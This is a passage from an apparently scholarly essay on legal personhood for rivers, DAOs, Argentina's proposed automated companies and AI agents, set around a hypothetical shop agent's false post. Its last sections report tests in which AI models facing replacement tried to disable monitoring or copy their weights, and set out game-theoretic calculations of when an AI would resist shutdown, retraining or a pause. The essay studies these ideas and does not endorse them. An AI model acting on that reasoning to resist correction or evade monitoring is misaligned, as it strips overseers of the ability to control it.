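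Two people act for the river through an office called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. The nominators jointly appoint both for three years, and neither side alone can dismiss them. The two must act by agreement and in the river's interests, "for no other purpose". *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) announced that the first holders would be Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira.

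The settlement included NZ$80 million in redress for the iwi. The Crown also agreed to put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health and to pay NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards the guardian's costs. The annual payment has to cover fees, advisers and office work, so it would leave little for a lawsuit against a power company.

Several rules hold the guardian accountable. It publishes an annual report, which a minister presents to Parliament, and the Auditor-General audits the office, though the guardian chooses the auditor for the river's own accounts, including the fund. The guardian's approval of a project also has limited effect. A New Zealand council normally disregards a project's effects on anyone who has approved it in writing, but if the river's guardian approves a project, the council must still consider the harm to the river.

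### What the status changed

The Act transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, and nobody may sell or mortgage them. It did not give the river ownership of its water or fish. Existing permits, private property rights and public access continued. This protected Genesis Energy, the power company that diverts the headwaters. Genesis also appoints one member of the group of up to 17 that writes the river's strategy.

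A company that wants to dam the river or discharge waste into it still applies to the council and does not need the guardian's consent. The council must tell the guardian about significant applications and may treat it as an affected party. Councils must "recognise and provide for" the river's status when they write their plans for the region, but need only have "particular regard" to it when they decide on a single permit. In both cases they must explain in writing how they did so. The guardian has more say over the riverbed, because anyone who wants to use it, for example to build a jetty, may need the guardian's consent.

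Gerrard Albert, who chaired the iwi's trust when the Act passed, gives a modest example of the Act's practical effect in KSL TV's *New Zealand river’s personhood status offers hope to Māori, against river’s degradation*. The local council tried to build a bridge for cyclists and pedestrians as it would have before the Act, but found that it first had to consult the iwi and the community.

The river formally has the liabilities of any legal person, but the Act removes the ones most likely to matter. The river is not liable for contamination from when the Crown held the land, for structures and authorised activities that predate the transfer, or for the public's use of the water. Albert notes that nobody can sue the river over a drowning as they might sue a homeowner who failed to fence a pool.

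Suppose a mooring on the riverbed gives way and wrecks a boat. If the mooring was there before the transfer, the river owes nothing, and the boat's owner has to pursue the mooring's owner or, in some cases, the Crown. If the guardian installed it after the transfer, the river may be liable, and the guardian must answer the claim.

The guardian must award the NZ$30 million as competitive grants, so a creditor would have difficulty collecting from that money. The guardian may, however, spend the interest on the costs of its work, which could include a court award. A creditor probably cannot take the riverbed, because the Act bars its sale. If the guardian cannot pay, it notifies the iwi's trust and two ministers, who may help but do not have to.

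### What researchers have found on the Whanganui

Nobody seems to have shown that the Whanganui River is cleaner because of the Act, and no pollution lawsuit in the river's name appears to have reached judgment. Choi (2025), in *Reimagining riverine rights*, compares the Whanganui with rivers in Bangladesh and Australia and finds that legal status helps address past wrongs, but that its practical effect depends on whether institutions can carry out the law. The study relied on documents because Choi could not do fieldwork. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River’s legal personhood* (2026) reports that Raffaele Sindoni spent five months in Whanganui studying how the Act has worked, but is still transcribing his interviews.

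In *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*, Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024) say that little has been written on what the river's legal personhood means in practice. They studied the renewal of Whanganui's port and the work of the river's strategy group. Both involve many organisations working together and do not depend on the river suing anyone.

Public bodies may also fail to do their part. In 2025 New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General examined how public organisations were carrying out settlements with Māori in general. Every audited organisation with settlement commitments had difficulty meeting some of them as intended.

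A more basic criticism is that the state kept control. Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the Act celebrates Māori ideas while leaving decisions to the Crown, and that the river becomes a legal subject "only through human proxies". The point about proxies is weak unless the objection is to who chooses them, since any river would need them. The point about decisions is much stronger, because the councils can still grant water permits against the guardian's wishes.

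Other rivers have gained protection without personhood. *River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* (Husband, 2026) reports that iwi won an Environment Court case in June 2026 that strengthened protection for the Waikato and Waipā rivers. The iwi relied on Te Ture Whaimana, a statutory vision for restoring the rivers. One case cannot settle which approach works better, but it suggests that a rule binding the people who issue permits can matter more than a river's legal status.

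### The Ganges and the flood victims

On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries to be legal persons. SCC Online reports that they would have the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The court treated the rivers as minors and appointed three officials as their guardians: the director of Namami Gange, a programme to clean the Ganges; Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary, the state's top civil servant; and its Advocate General, the state's top lawyer.

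The New Zealand settlement took years to negotiate and included a fund and a list of excluded liabilities. The Indian rivers got their status from a court judgment, which the state soon appealed. According to HuffPost India (2017), the state asked whether people harmed in a flood could sue the Chief Secretary and whether the state would have to pay. It also objected that the rivers flow through other states, as Bar and Bench notes. On 7 July the Supreme Court suspended the judgment.

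One reply to the flood argument, published in Down To Earth, is that the victims have encroached on the floodplain. This might defeat some claims, but floods also reach people who built where the authorities allowed it. Even if every claim failed, somebody would have to defend the river in court and pay the lawyers.

The choice of guardians was also poor. An Advocate General represents the state in court, so if a state sewage works polluted the Ganges, the river's guardian would also be the polluter's lawyer. The order lasted less than four months, which was too short to change the water quality or to find out whether the guardians would have sued.

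### Colombia, Spain and Ohio

Three other places gave a river, a lagoon and a lake rights without making them answer for harm.

| | Atrato River, Colombia | Mar Menor lagoon, Spain | Lake Erie, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rights | Constitutional Court ruling, 2016 | National law, 2022 | Toledo city vote, 2019 |
| Who can sue | Guardians from the government and local communities | Anyone, in the lagoon's name | The city or any resident |
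| Who pays | Public bodies that the court ordered to act | The losing side repays a successful claimant's legal costs | Polluters, for restoring the lake |
| Who checks the guardian | Three national watchdogs | Anyone can sue if the guardians do nothing | There was no guardian |

Colombia's court acted because illegal mining was damaging the Atrato. It ordered the government to name a guardian and the river's communities to choose another, which avoided Uttarakhand's mistake of relying only on officials. The ruling led to new plans and gave the communities a formal role. But illegal mining continued in the following years, as miners who already ignored the mining laws had little reason to respect the river's rights.

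Fertiliser from farms damaged Spain's Mar Menor lagoon so badly that dead fish washed ashore in large numbers in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for the law that made the lagoon a legal person. The far-right party Vox challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court upheld it by seven votes to five in November 2024. The government did not issue detailed rules for the lagoon's guardians until 2025, so it is early to judge the law's effect on the water.

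If anyone can sue, an idle or compromised guardian cannot block a case, but people who disagree about what is good for the lagoon can all claim to speak for it. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a company could easily exploit it by suing a competitor in the name of the competitor's own agent.

Toledo's voters passed the Lake Erie Bill of Rights after a toxic algae bloom in 2014 left about half a million people without safe tap water for three days. The measure gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm partnership sued the day after the vote, fearing liability for fertiliser. A citizens' group asked to join the case on behalf of itself and the lake, but Judge Jack Zouhary refused. In February 2020 he struck the measure down as unconstitutionally vague because it didn't make clear what conduct it prohibited. He also found that Toledo had tried to regulate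 far beyond its borders. Ohio's legislature had already barred lawsuits on behalf of nature in 2019. The measure never produced a pollution case, and a numerical limit on fertiliser would have been harder to attack as vague.

### A river sues and a ship pays

A river with legal personhood can bring a claim through its guardian, but lawmakers have usually limited or ignored claims against it. American courts do the opposite with ships, letting people sue a ship but not letting the ship sue in its own name.

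There are good reasons to be lenient with a river that is held liable. Nobody built the Whanganui for profit, and a large damages award against it would use up money meant for cleaning it. An AI agent is different because somebody set it up for a purpose and may profit from what it does.

In a place that has not barred personhood for AI, a legislature could give the shop owner's agent a status like the Whanganui's. The agent's guardian could then sue the platform for closing the agent's account. If the shop owner remained liable, the manufacturer would still collect only $15,000 of its $100,000. If the agent's status replaced the owner's liability, the manufacturer could claim only against the agent, and it might collect nothing if the law reserved the agent's money for the agent's upkeep.

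One part of the Whanganui settlement would be worth copying. When the Crown transferred the riverbed, it stayed liable for contamination from the years when it held the land. Similarly, an operator who transferred an agent to a guardian would stay liable for what the agent had already done and for defects in how the operator had set it up. Otherwise, an operator who expected a lawsuit could escape liability by declaring the agent independent.

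New Zealand's law is also better than most platform terms at giving outsiders someone to contact. The boat owner with the broken mooring can write to two named people who hold a public office with audited accounts. Joel Leibo and colleagues want a similar point of contact for agents with no identifiable owner.

### Who could be an agent's guardian?

The shop owner knows the agent best but wants it to win customers, so would have no reason to restrain it. The model's developer might be liable for its defects and would not want a guardian investigating them. A platform such as Amazon may have a competing agent. A government agency has less at stake commercially, but an agent's guardian might have to sue the government, as the Ganges's guardians might have had to.

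An independent trustee could avoid these conflicts, but not if the fee came from the agent's earnings, because the trustee would then want the agent to keep earning. A fixed payment from public funds, like the one for the Whanganui, would be safer but expensive. At NZ$200,000 a year each, guardians for the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook would cost NZ$300 billion a year. In practice, one guardian would have to act for thousands of agents, some of which would be trading with one another or working for competitors.

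The guardian would also need to know what is good for the agent. The Whanganui's guardians can look at the water and the fish, and they answer to iwi whose connection with the river goes back centuries. An agent's guardian could ask the agent, but the answer would depend on its training and on instructions that the operator can rewrite. If a shop owner added a line to the personality file stating that the agent wishes to keep posting, the guardian would have trouble telling whether the wish was the agent's or the owner's.

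Choosing guardians as is done for the Whanganui might reduce the conflict. The operator could nominate one guardian and a regulator the other, and neither could act or be dismissed without the other side's agreement. A rule like New Zealand's on written approvals could also stop the guardians from consenting to harm to outsiders. This arrangement might suit a very valuable agent, but it would cost far more than most shops could justify.

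Even a guardian with no conflict of interest would be a poor supervisor for the manufacturer. The manufacturer wants somebody to read the agent's instructions, take down the post about the child seats and, if necessary, switch the agent off. The Whanganui's guardians must act only in the river's interests. If an agent's guardian had the same duty, and the law counted continued operation as one of the agent's interests, the guardian would have to oppose switching it off.

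## Companies run by software, from the Ooki DAO to Argentina's bill

Some businesses that run on software have had no legal form, which made them hard to take to court. The best-known examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO uses code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, to apply its rules and manage its funds. Its members hold tradable tokens that usually let them vote on changes. Most DAOs have had little to do with AI, but some years before AI agents, they raised the question of who is responsible for a business with no staff and no registered owner.

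### A lawsuit delivered to a chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to its token holders, who became the Ooki DAO. Kistner had told them that after the handover, the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued the Ooki DAO in September 2022. The agency settled with bZeroX and its founders at the same time, according to Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations*. The case against the DAO was harder because a lawsuit normally cannot proceed until the defendant has received the papers. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that the CFTC could find neither a physical address nor anyone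 publicly identified with the DAO. The agency asked the court to let it deliver the papers through the DAO's help chat box and online forum.

Two large investors in cryptocurrency projects, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs opposing this way of serving the lawsuit. Judge William Orrick allowed it, partly because members had already been discussing the lawsuit on the forum. The CFTC also served Bean and Kistner in person, Katten notes.

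Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. Judge Orrick held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which already defines the term to include associations. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. The CFTC (2023) announced that the court also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the agency.

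Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that the CFTC called the decision precedent-setting and a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law by using a DAO. The decision is a good precedent for serving legal papers on a defendant with no office, but a weaker one on the law itself, because no defendant appeared to argue the other side. It also leaves open who must pay the $643,542, because a judgment against a DAO does not by itself identify the token holders who should pay, and the court may be unable to reach the DAO's blockchain wallet.

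The order to shut down the website was more practical. It covered any company that hosted the site or registered its web address, so it did not depend on the DAO's cooperation. A court could act through those companies, as it can act through a port to hold a ship. But the trading software ran on a blockchain, so taking down the website would not delete it.

### Partners who never signed anything

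American law assigns a default legal form to people who run a business together without choosing one. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the full amount from the richest one.

A theft from Bean and Kistner's software led to an early test of this rule. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers into giving up access and stole about $55 million, and customers sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in southern California let them argue that the DAO was a partnership and that people with voting tokens were partners.

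*Samuels v. Lido DAO* involved much richer defendants. Lido pools its customers' ether, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money when the price fell. He sued the DAO and several of its large investors, claiming that Lido had sold the tokens without the registration that securities law requires.

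In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly proceed. Samuels had alleged that these investors bought substantial stakes in Lido and took a real part in governing it, which is roughly what a partner does. It didn't matter that they had never agreed to a partnership, because under California law people can form one without intending to. Chhabria dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about its role.

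This was an early ruling, for which the judge assumed the claimant's account was true. It did not decide whether Lido broke the law or whether someone with a few tokens is a partner. Still, without limited liability, Lido's investors faced a claim on everything they owned.

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented when the agency brought its Ooki case. The CFTC had treated token holders as members of the DAO if they had voted, so a person who voted to fix a fault became liable while one who ignored it did not. Her objection is a good one, because outsiders want somebody to watch the software. Chhabria's focus on active investors has a milder form of the same problem.

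Registration protects members from personal liability, and Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. But it may not help the people they harm. Suppose the shop owner in the child-seat case runs the shop with two friends, and they never register a company. The owner has $15,000, the friends have $40,000 and $200,000, and the business has $5,000 of its own. If a court treats them as partners and finds them liable for the agent's false post, the manufacturer collects its full $100,000. If they had put the business into a company with the same $5,000, the friends who took no part in the post would owe nothing.

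The manufacturer benefits from the missing paperwork only if it can identify the three friends. If they used false names and kept the money in a wallet that no court can open, the manufacturer gets nothing.

### What Argentina's bill requires

Argentina's current companies law, in force since 1972, does not provide for a company without persons, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace it, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, is the bill's main advocate.

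Milei presented the plan in the *Financial Times* as a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run and that could have no human shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that he called limited liability a precondition for such businesses and cited *Sarcuni*. That case gave injured customers more people to sue, but Milei cited it to argue for protecting those people from liability.

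The draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is less unusual than its publicity suggests. Under it, a company of any type counts as automated if AI agents or other autonomous systems do its ordinary work without employees. Such a company must declare this in its articles of association and put "Automatizada" in its name. The draft also creates a new type of company for DAOs, provided the code is an essential part of how the business governs itself and not just a bookkeeping tool.

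On both routes, the company is the legal person, not the AI agent. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a company with no shareholders, but the draft bill defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contributing to it. Those persons can be other companies, and a single-member company can own another single-member company, so the nearest human may be several layers away. Milei promised in his article that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

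An automated company would come close to the corporation without people that Dan-Cohen imagined, except that the draft keeps several humans around it.

| Role | When the draft requires it | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of an automated company | Always, though a company may hold the post if it names a human to do the job | Harm from their own carelessness or intent, including poor supervision of the AI |
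| Legal representative of a DAO | Always, and must be human | Intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the articles or instructions |
| Promoter, who signs a DAO's founding document | When the DAO forms | Debts from setting it up, without limit, until registration |
| Compliance officer of a DAO | Only if it must register with the financial intelligence unit, which combats money laundering | Dealing with that unit (one of the representatives takes on the job) |

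The promoter's unlimited liability, which press reports emphasized, is almost no use to the manufacturer. It covers only debts the promoter incurs in creating the DAO, and the DAO takes over those debts once it is registered, which frees the promoter. By the time an agent posts anything about child seats, the promoter is probably no longer liable.

The administrator's liability is much more useful. Administrators may let an AI system make decisions, but they must still configure it and supervise its results, and using AI does not reduce their responsibility. They do not guarantee a good outcome, so a careful administrator owes nothing if the agent misbehaves. These rules are better than Moltbook's terms, which make the user responsible without specifying what the user should check.

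The draft is more lenient with a DAO's representative. It does not list ordinary carelessness among the things the representative answers for, so an injured outsider would have to show that a law, rule or instruction was broken. It also does not require the representative to be able to pause the code. The representative signs whatever needs a human signature and may have no more power over the software than Bean and Kistner said they had.

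The table below continues the example of the three friends. The shop owner is the administrator or representative, and nobody pierces the corporate veil.

| How the friends run the shop | What the manufacturer collects |
|---|---|
| No legal form, and a court treats them as partners | $100,000 |
| No legal form, and nobody can identify them or reach the money | $0 |
| Automated company, with careful supervision | $5,000 |
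| Automated company, with careless supervision that caused the harm | $20,000 |
| DAO under the draft, with a representative who was merely careless | $5,000 |

### What an outsider could find and stop

Argentina's draft would have avoided the difficulty the CFTC had in serving the Ooki DAO through a chat box. A company with no physical office would have to register an electronic address, and anything sent there would count as delivered. The register would be free and open to everyone, so the manufacturer could look up the company's name and the people who run it. A DAO would also have to register the blockchain address of its code, report within 30 days if it replaces that code, and keep each share linked to an identified holder.

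The public file contains no financial accounts, so the manufacturer would learn whom to sue but not whether the company had $5,000 or $5 million. Neither the article on automated companies nor the section on DAOs requires minimum capital or insurance. A registry could not add such a requirement on its own, because the bill bars registries from restricting or placing conditions on what the law allows.

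A simplified company, one of the types that can be automated, would be registered within 24 hours of filing. That would remove some of what discourages owners from splitting a business among many small companies.

Argentine courts could set this protection aside when somebody uses a company's separate personality to frustrate the rights of third parties. The claimant would not have to prove an intention to defraud, so the test looks easier to meet than the American one. But under the draft, judges would also have to use this power restrictively, so the manufacturer could not count on it.

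Officials may demand information from a DAO, but they need a court order to examine code protected as intellectual property or a trade secret. That rule is defensible for a trading algorithm, but an AI agent's protected material may well include the instructions that explain its actions.

Two of the grounds for dissolving a DAO show how little a legal form controls software. The first is that someone changes the code so that it no longer identifies shareholders. Dissolution is then automatic, but it takes effect only when somebody registers the change, which a person trying to hide shareholders is unlikely to do. The second is that everyone permanently loses access to the code. Code on a public blockchain can keep running after that, so dissolving the company would leave a working program and no legal person, roughly the situation the CFTC faced at the start of the Ooki DAO case.

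### The change in August

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August.

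On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, told the committee that automated companies would need a responsible person, and that she wanted to make that responsibility far firmer than in the draft. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original text had no such requirement. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes a change of course after weeks of objections.

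The retreat looks smaller next to the May draft, which already required every company to have a person or another company as administrator and every DAO to have a human representative. Bullrich added that the board should include at least one member capable of controlling automated systems. She spoke both of "physical" people being responsible and of a legal person filling the seat, which are quite different promises. If a company can fill the seat, the draft's existing rule becomes important, because it requires that company to name a human to do the work and makes the company jointly responsible for what that human does.

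Even a strict version would help the manufacturer mostly by giving it the name of a responsible human. That person could add at most $15,000 if they are the shop owner, and possibly less if they are an employee the owner hired to sign things.

A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, covers automated companies and DAOs, includes safeguards for third parties, and refers to human responsibility in its title. On 19 August the government's bill was still in the Senate committee, its revised wording was not final, and a vote by the full Senate was at least three weeks away. It is unclear whether the Senate has voted since, so the rules described here are those of the May draft.

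### Is a registered company easier to control?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in June, arguing that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of accountability gap that company law exists to close. Milei had compared his reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the town the Dutch built on Jayakarta's site.

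Milei answered in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), which the Oficina del Presidente published on 18 June. His main argument is that legal personhood gives an organisation its own assets and gathers its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he wrote, it is more important that people can identify the assets behind them. He would rather have a company's net worth to claim against "than no protection at all". A court could also dissolve the company or seize its assets.

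This is a good argument against leaving software with no identifiable owner, as in the second row of the last table, where registration would raise the amount the manufacturer could recover from nothing to $5,000. But for most agents, the alternative to registration isn't "no protection at all". The law already holds Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and it may treat Lido's investors as partners. Registration would replace claims against parties like these with a claim on whatever the registered company owns.

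The people most likely to register are also the ones a court could already find. The three friends would cut their exposure from everything they own to $5,000, so they have a strong reason to register. A group that has hidden successfully gains much less. It might still come forward to get a bank account or a contract with a supplier, and Milei's case depends on how often that would happen. Nobody has measured this, because no country has run such a system at scale.

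Harari and Milei also disagreed about punishment. Harari thought an AI would behave recklessly because no court can send it to prison. He also wrote that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei noticed the tension between these claims and argued that an AI with so much at stake would be more cautious than a human executive.

Both assume that an AI system cares what happens to its company. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions, and an owner who can open another company the next day has little reason to make it care. Fear of bankruptcy can also encourage risk-taking, because a nearly broke company gains from a risky bet that might save it, while creditors bear most of the loss if the bet fails. Akey and Appel studied nearly insolvent polluters run by human managers, and an AI manager could face the same temptation.

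Milei expects AI to lower the cost of starting a business and so produce many small firms instead of a few giants. That would be good for competition, but each firm would have less money to pay claims against it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objected on different grounds. According to The Next Web, he wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This fits the general law, under which a laptop's owner is responsible for what they do with it. It is a weaker objection to the Argentine text, which gives standing to companies. It would be stronger if the agent itself could hold shares or sue.

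Senator Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, told reporters that nobody would answer for harm caused by one of these companies (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026). That is not literally true, because the company would be liable with its assets and a careless administrator with their own. But he is nearly right when the company has only $5,000 and its administrator was careful, because a victim could recover very little. His party could fix much of this by asking for compulsory insurance, which would help the manufacturer more than another human signature.

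### American states that bar AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws saying that an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, examined the Idaho and Utah laws and asked legislators for their reasons. Tammy Nichols, who backed Idaho's law, said AI personhood could undermine individual accountability and create confusion by giving machines the same standing as people or corporations "in courts and contracts". A Utah legislator said that a person is a human being. Kalantry replies that being human cannot be the test, because both states still treat corporations as persons.

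She also opposes AI personhood, but because she fears, as Chesterman does, that it would shield developers and leave victims with a defendant who has no money. She doubts that a compulsory bond would solve this, since nobody knows how much harm it should cover, and would rather let victims sue developers directly. The shipping example partly supports her, since the manufacturer was worse off when a bond replaced a rich operator's liability.

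These laws don't specifically address platform terms and probably have little effect on most of them. SpaceMolt's terms allow an AI agent to be a party, but an Idaho court would look for the operator instead, as it probably would under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* even without such a law. A clause making the agent "responsible" for its own posts would also fail, as it would almost anywhere.

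A platform that broke a promise to give "the agent" notice before removing it might argue that in Idaho it had promised nobody anything. A court would more likely let the shop owner enforce the promise, but a careful drafter would name the owner. Likewise, if a promise to keep an agent running or preserve its memory is made to a human trustee or a company, they can enforce it whatever the agent's legal status.

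A bar on AI personhood therefore removes one excuse, but it does not identify whom to sue or make operators register, carry insurance or keep logs. California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy addresses the excuse more directly, since a defendant could blame the AI's autonomy without claiming that the AI is a person.

The bars on AI personhood also leave company law unchanged. Idaho's law preserves the personhood of corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, and Utah's keeps legal personality for entities other than individuals. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued for about a decade that ordinary company law already lets software control a company. A person could form one, write into its agreement that it will follow the software's decisions, and then leave. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so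 Bayern proposes having two companies own each other. Critics doubt that a court would accept this arrangement, and nobody seems to have tested it in a contested case.

Idaho would probably also recognise a company lawfully formed abroad. If Argentina passed the May draft, an Idaho shop could end up trading with an "Automatizada" company from Buenos Aires, and the company could sue the shop in an Idaho court over an unpaid bill. If the company's agent defamed the shop, the shop could sue the company, and also its administrator if he or she had supervised the agent carelessly, but it would have to collect any judgment in Argentina.

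## Proposals to give AI agents rights that bind people

When a platform promises to notify an agent before removing it, the right to that notice belongs to a person or a company. Some scholars want AI systems to hold rights themselves and enforce them against people, including their own operators and developers. Today an operator can pause an agent, rewrite its instructions or delete it without giving a reason. An agent with enforceable rights might be able to prevent some of this.

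### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had the right to make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims. They define AGI as AI that is at least as smart as people and can carry out long plans. Their argument does not depend on whether AGI is conscious. They expect that AGI's goals will not exactly match what its developers want.

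Under current law, the developer owns the system and may alter or delete it. If the system shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. But the system cannot achieve its goals if the owner shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models tried to disable monitoring, or to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to another server.

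Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The table shows what each side gets.

| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
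| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers matter only relative to one another. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI ignores them, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

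Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. They also argue that a right not to be shut down would not be enough by itself, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only at its owner's expense. In the table, each side needs at least 5,000 to have no reason to attack a peaceful opponent, but peace produces only 6,000 in total, so no way of dividing it can satisfy both.

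Contracts can benefit both humans and AIs. For example, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power that it could use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein rely on billions of ordinary deals to keep the peace, since these would make each side more valuable to the other as a trading partner than as a defeated enemy. They do not expect a court to enforce a general peace treaty, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

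### How much trade would keep the peace

The table's payoffs give a rough idea of how much trade this would take. Suppose each side expects to gain a further 3,000 from trade (an illustrative figure, not Salib and Goldstein's). Peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable only if each side expects the other to keep the peace.

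The more the two sides gain from trade, the less trust they need. If trade is worth 3,000, staying peaceful is the better choice only when the chance that the other side will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 12,000, that threshold rises to about 91%. This supports Salib and Goldstein's argument if trade with AGI is as valuable as they expect.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people would have something to sell even to an AI that was better at every task, because its time would be too valuable to spend on all of them. This argument from comparative advantage shows that the AI would gain from trade, but not that it would gain more than by taking people's land, electricity and computers. An AI that was growing stronger might trade peacefully until an attack became more profitable. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to "moderate-power" systems, which could do great damage but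 would risk a lot in an all-out conflict. They acknowledge that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people.

Treating humans as one player is also a simplification. A developer who shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Salib and Goldstein recognise this mismatch, which is a good argument for regulating shutdown decisions even if AI has no rights.

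### What the rights would stop people from doing

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to trade but not a right to exist. The two are hard to separate, because a promise of computing power is worthless to an AI if the company can delete the AI before providing it. For the contracts to reassure the AI, the law would probably have to prevent at least some shutdowns, such as those meant to avoid keeping a promise. A court would then have to decide why a company had shut down its system.

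Suppose the agent in the child-seat case had these rights and had earned $4,000. The shop owner's agent is much less capable than the systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind, but legislators might extend the rights to less capable systems than they would. If the shop owner remained liable, the manufacturer could collect the owner's $15,000 and the agent's $4,000, for a total of $19,000 of its $100,000. If the agent's liability replaced the owner's, the manufacturer could collect only the $4,000.

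Getting the post removed could become harder. Today the platform can delete it and close the account, but an agent with its own contract could ask a court to restore the account, and the post might stay up while the court decided. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. Agents could probably file lawsuits far more cheaply than people can, so courts would need a way to deal with thousands of weak claims.

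Salib and Goldstein reasonably reply that an agent with property has something to lose. They see private rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AGI, since a fine cannot deter a system that owns nothing and expects to be shut down. Their argument holds only if the agent cares about what it owns and cannot move its money to a copy of itself before a court acts.

### When an agent would accept a pause

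In Salib and Goldstein's game, shutting an AI down is part of an attack meant to be final. Most real interventions are much smaller, such as pausing an agent for an hour to read its logs. The law professor Wulf Kaal asks when an agent would do better to accept a pause than to resist it, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). Kaal sets aside whether agents should have rights and considers an agent whose reputation rests on a record of past work that it could lose through misconduct.

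Such an agent may prefer a temporary pause to resisting if it would keep its record and whatever it needs to resume work, would lose the record if caught resisting, and can wait for enough of what it wants. An indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. The incentive also weakens if someone might wrongly destroy the record, by mistake or for their own benefit.

A calculation illustrates the point (the numbers are not Kaal's). Suppose the agent's record and future work are worth 1 to it. If it accepts a pause, it keeps a share *d* of that value, because some opportunities will expire in the meantime. If it resists, someone catches it with probability *q* and it loses everything. Otherwise it keeps the full value, so resisting is worth 1 − *q* on average. The agent does better by accepting when *d* is greater than 1 − *q*.

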